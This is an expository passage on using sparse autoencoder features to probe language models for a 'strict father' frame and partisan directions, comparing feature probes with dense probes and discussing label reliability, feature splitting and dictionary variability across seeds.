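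In one more favourable result, a single feature in a dictionary of a million seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with a well-known grammar dataset really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models rejected about 25 percent of the dataset's labels. On those examples, a classifier based on this feature agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression trained on the original labels. This makes sense because a feature learned without labels can't learn their mistakes. But logistic regression also helped find the mislabelled sentences.

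Other studies have reported an advantage for features, often after combining activations from many tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 tasks by taking each feature's maximum over the text. Feature probes then beat the last-token baseline on 19.6 percent of tasks, up from 2.2 percent. When the baseline could also combine tokens, using a learned weighting, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that the choice of baseline matters, but caution that it may not explain every disagreement, because the studies also differ in models, data and feature selection.

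The number of features matters a great deal too. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B and probed them for sentiment, news topics and emotions, averaging each feature over a text's tokens:

| Input to the probe | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 selected feature | 58% |
| 20 selected features | 79% |
| 100 selected features | 83% |
| All dimensions of the hidden state | 86% |
| 20 random features | 46% |

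The first row is a harsh test because some of these tasks have more than two classes, which one feature can hardly separate. With 20 features taken from the last token instead of averaged across tokens, accuracy was 71 percent. A frame probe that reads only the last token may therefore miss features that were active on the words describing the father taking the bicycle away.

The gap between features and dense probes also appears in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial hidden states built from known features. The best dictionary detected those features with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression on the hidden states. So a dictionary can represent a feature imperfectly even when the feature is a single direction.

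Better dictionaries may improve some of this. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changed how the encoder scores features in Qwen3-8B and raised the accuracy of one-feature probes on eight datasets from 67 to 81 percent. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), probes using one group of dictionaries for the smaller Gemma-2-2B averaged 76.5 percent with one feature and 81.0 percent with five, on 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. Failing to find a frame feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has no direction for the frame.

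These comparisons are mostly useful for choosing a detection method, and a dense probe is probably the right choice for detecting strict father stories. To locate the frame, we need to know whether one learned feature does better than one raw dimension on the same texts. Kantamneni and colleagues and Delisle and Tan don't test this, because their baselines all use the whole hidden state or combinations of its dimensions. Nobody seems to have tested it for the two family frames.

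### A frame can split into several features

The features a sparse autoencoder learns may not match Lakoff's frames, because feature splitting can spread a broad concept over several narrower features. The strict father frame, for example, might be divided into one feature for parents who punish children, another for demanding coaches, and others for sermons on obedience and speeches about welfare.

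Suppose five features each respond to a different fifth of the strict father texts and never to the controls. A probe on one of them detects 20 percent of the frame texts and gets 60 percent accuracy on balanced classes, while a probe on all five gets 100 percent. This is the union of features that Gurnee and colleagues described, although the rising scores could be mistaken for superposition.

Absorption is harder to notice. A general punishment feature might not activate on Leo's story because a narrower feature for grounded children already covers the punishment, and using one feature instead of two better satisfies the sparsity rule. The general feature then has unexplained gaps. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is missing.

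Kantamneni and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a feature for the phrase "living room". In English texts, the feature had a 99 percent chance of ranking a text with the phrase above one without it. When they translated the texts into French, the chance fell to 64 percent, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A strict father feature found in GPT-4's stories could have similar gaps for newspaper columns or policy debates.

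### Labels that claim too much

Dictionaries usually come with automatic labels. A language model reads some texts that activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". The French test shows that this label is too broad. Other labels are simply wrong. A feature labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified places in Italy almost perfectly.

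To test feature labels, Delisle and Tan asked a second language model to predict from a label whether the feature would be active on a given text. For a random sample of features in Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions ranked a text that activated the feature above a random text that didn't about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This fell to about 68 percent when the text that didn't activate the feature activated a similar one. A label such as "strict parental discipline" could therefore be good enough to distinguish texts about parental discipline from texts about cooking, but not from texts about strict schoolteachers.

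Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis to test on new texts, including difficult negatives. They report that automatic interpretability scores were similar, in several settings, for dictionaries trained on real models and on randomised models. A plausible label alone is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the concept.

Confounded texts also remain a problem, because the researcher uses labelled texts to choose the features. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found one feature that ranked the two kinds correctly 82 percent of the time. The feature mostly responded to punctuation, which worked because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. If the family stories were the labelled texts, a feature for the word "father" could be chosen in the same way.

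A dictionary makes it easier to spot such a confound, because a feature for "father" and one for discipline can be separate entries with their own examples. Whether they are separate depends on the text used to train the dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training data. Fathers and strictness often occur apart in ordinary text, but not in Asghari and Nenno's strict father stories, so a dictionary trained only on those stories would be of little use for separating them.

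### Partisan features before and after RLHF

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used a dictionary to break down the partisan direction from her earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into features. She compared this model with the base model, which had no instruction training or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model towards answers people prefer. Her TopK dictionary had 32,768 features, with 64 active per input, and she trained it on layer 18 hidden states from the earlier study's congressional tweets.

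Tam read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the most predictive features, and identified five features that seemed to represent political content. For one of them, all 30 tweets were Republican and attacked Joe Biden. She then gave both models 84 prompts, most of them on politics, history or science. The five features were occasionally active in the base model but stayed at zero on every prompt in the Instruct model. Across the prompts, 706 different features were active in the base model and 244 in the Instruct model.

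The Instruct model's text was balanced, yet its average position on the partisan direction was 0.169, on the Republican side. Because the decoder reconstructs the hidden state as a sum, Tam could split this number by source. The decoder's constant b contributed 0.114, which reflects the tweets used for training. The features contributed 0.041 and the reconstruction error 0.013. Most of the features' contribution came from one that responded to numbered lists, citations and formal language. The tweets that activated it most were mostly Republican, but they shared a format rather than a policy. This breakdown is an advantage of using a dictionary, since a dense probe would have given only the total.

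Her labels were still approximate. A feature she associated with social justice was also active in the base model on prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying cars.

Tam also steered both models along five individual features, three for style and two for policy. In the examples she gives, steering along the policy features changed the base model's text on political prompts, while the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. She concludes that RLHF cuts the link between partisan features and the text without deleting the features. The Instruct model seems more resistant, but in her earlier study, steering along the whole partisan direction changed its text, so the link can't be completely cut. The comparison also can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of the instruction training. And since the dictionary was trained on tweets, it may describe the Instruct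 model's answers to prompts poorly.

### Counting political features

In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) asked whether models with more political features are easier to steer. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Gemma-2-9B-IT on 126 political statements, using published dictionaries of about 131,000 features each. When steered towards conservative answers, Gemma gave more of them and almost never refused. Llama mostly refused more often, with average refusal rates between 5.5 and 10.5 percent.

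Across all the statements, 18,458 features were active in Gemma and 4,412 in Llama. On average, a statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. The paper's abstract calls these "political features", but the count seems to include every active feature except those for the marker that opens a text.

The ratio also depends on the dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found that a published Llama dictionary of this size activated about 35 features per token at layer 16, while two Gemma-2-9B dictionaries activated about 58 and 110 at layer 21. Some of the difference that Kabir and colleagues found may therefore come from how many features each dictionary activates per token rather than how much political information the models encode.

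Setting 71 selected features to zero made Gemma refuse more often on most topics. Kabir and colleagues take this as evidence that refusals can come from missing concepts rather than safety training. But they don't report setting 71 random features of similar size to zero for comparison, and they acknowledge that some of the failures may come from a general loss of ability.

### Few texts, many features

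Sparsity limits how many of the 32,768 features are candidates when choosing with 62 training texts. If 64 features are active on each text's last token, at most 62 × 64 = 3,968 different features can be active on any of the texts, which is fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. The other features can't affect the choice. The real number of candidates could be much smaller, since Tam's 84 prompts activated only 244 features in the Instruct model.

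Rare features can still appear to detect the frame by chance. Suppose a feature unrelated to the frame is active on five of the 62 texts. The chance that all five are frame texts is about 1 in 38, so among 200 such features, about five will look like perfectly precise detectors of part of the frame. Taking each feature's maximum activation over a whole story makes the problem worse, because many more features will be active somewhere in each story. The researcher still needs separate test texts and shuffled labels, as with raw dimensions.

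### Another dictionary, other features

Dimension 133 is the same for everyone who downloads Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but a learned feature also depends on how someone trained the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The dictionaries shared only 30 percent of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the hidden states rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

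Delisle and Tan found more agreement in the residual stream, where 44 to 68 percent of features were shared, depending on the model. They counted a feature as shared if the other dictionary had a direction within about 45 degrees of it. But in five models, only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage were shared. They trace this to massive activations, which put most of the variance along one direction that each dictionary builds from a different set of features. When they handled that direction separately, at least 73 percent of the top 50 were shared in the affected models.

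This problem should matter less for a frame probe on Llama, although the ordinary disagreement between dictionaries remains. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction dominates almost only at the first token. Handling it separately changed the accuracy of 20-feature probes by less than one percentage point in all eight models tested.

A researcher could check a strict father feature by training several dictionaries from different random seeds, selecting the best feature in each, and comparing these features' directions and their activations on new stories. If the directions agree, the feature probably reflects something in the model. If the features activate on the same stories but point in different directions, the frame can be read from the hidden states, but the feature that represents it depends on the dictionary.
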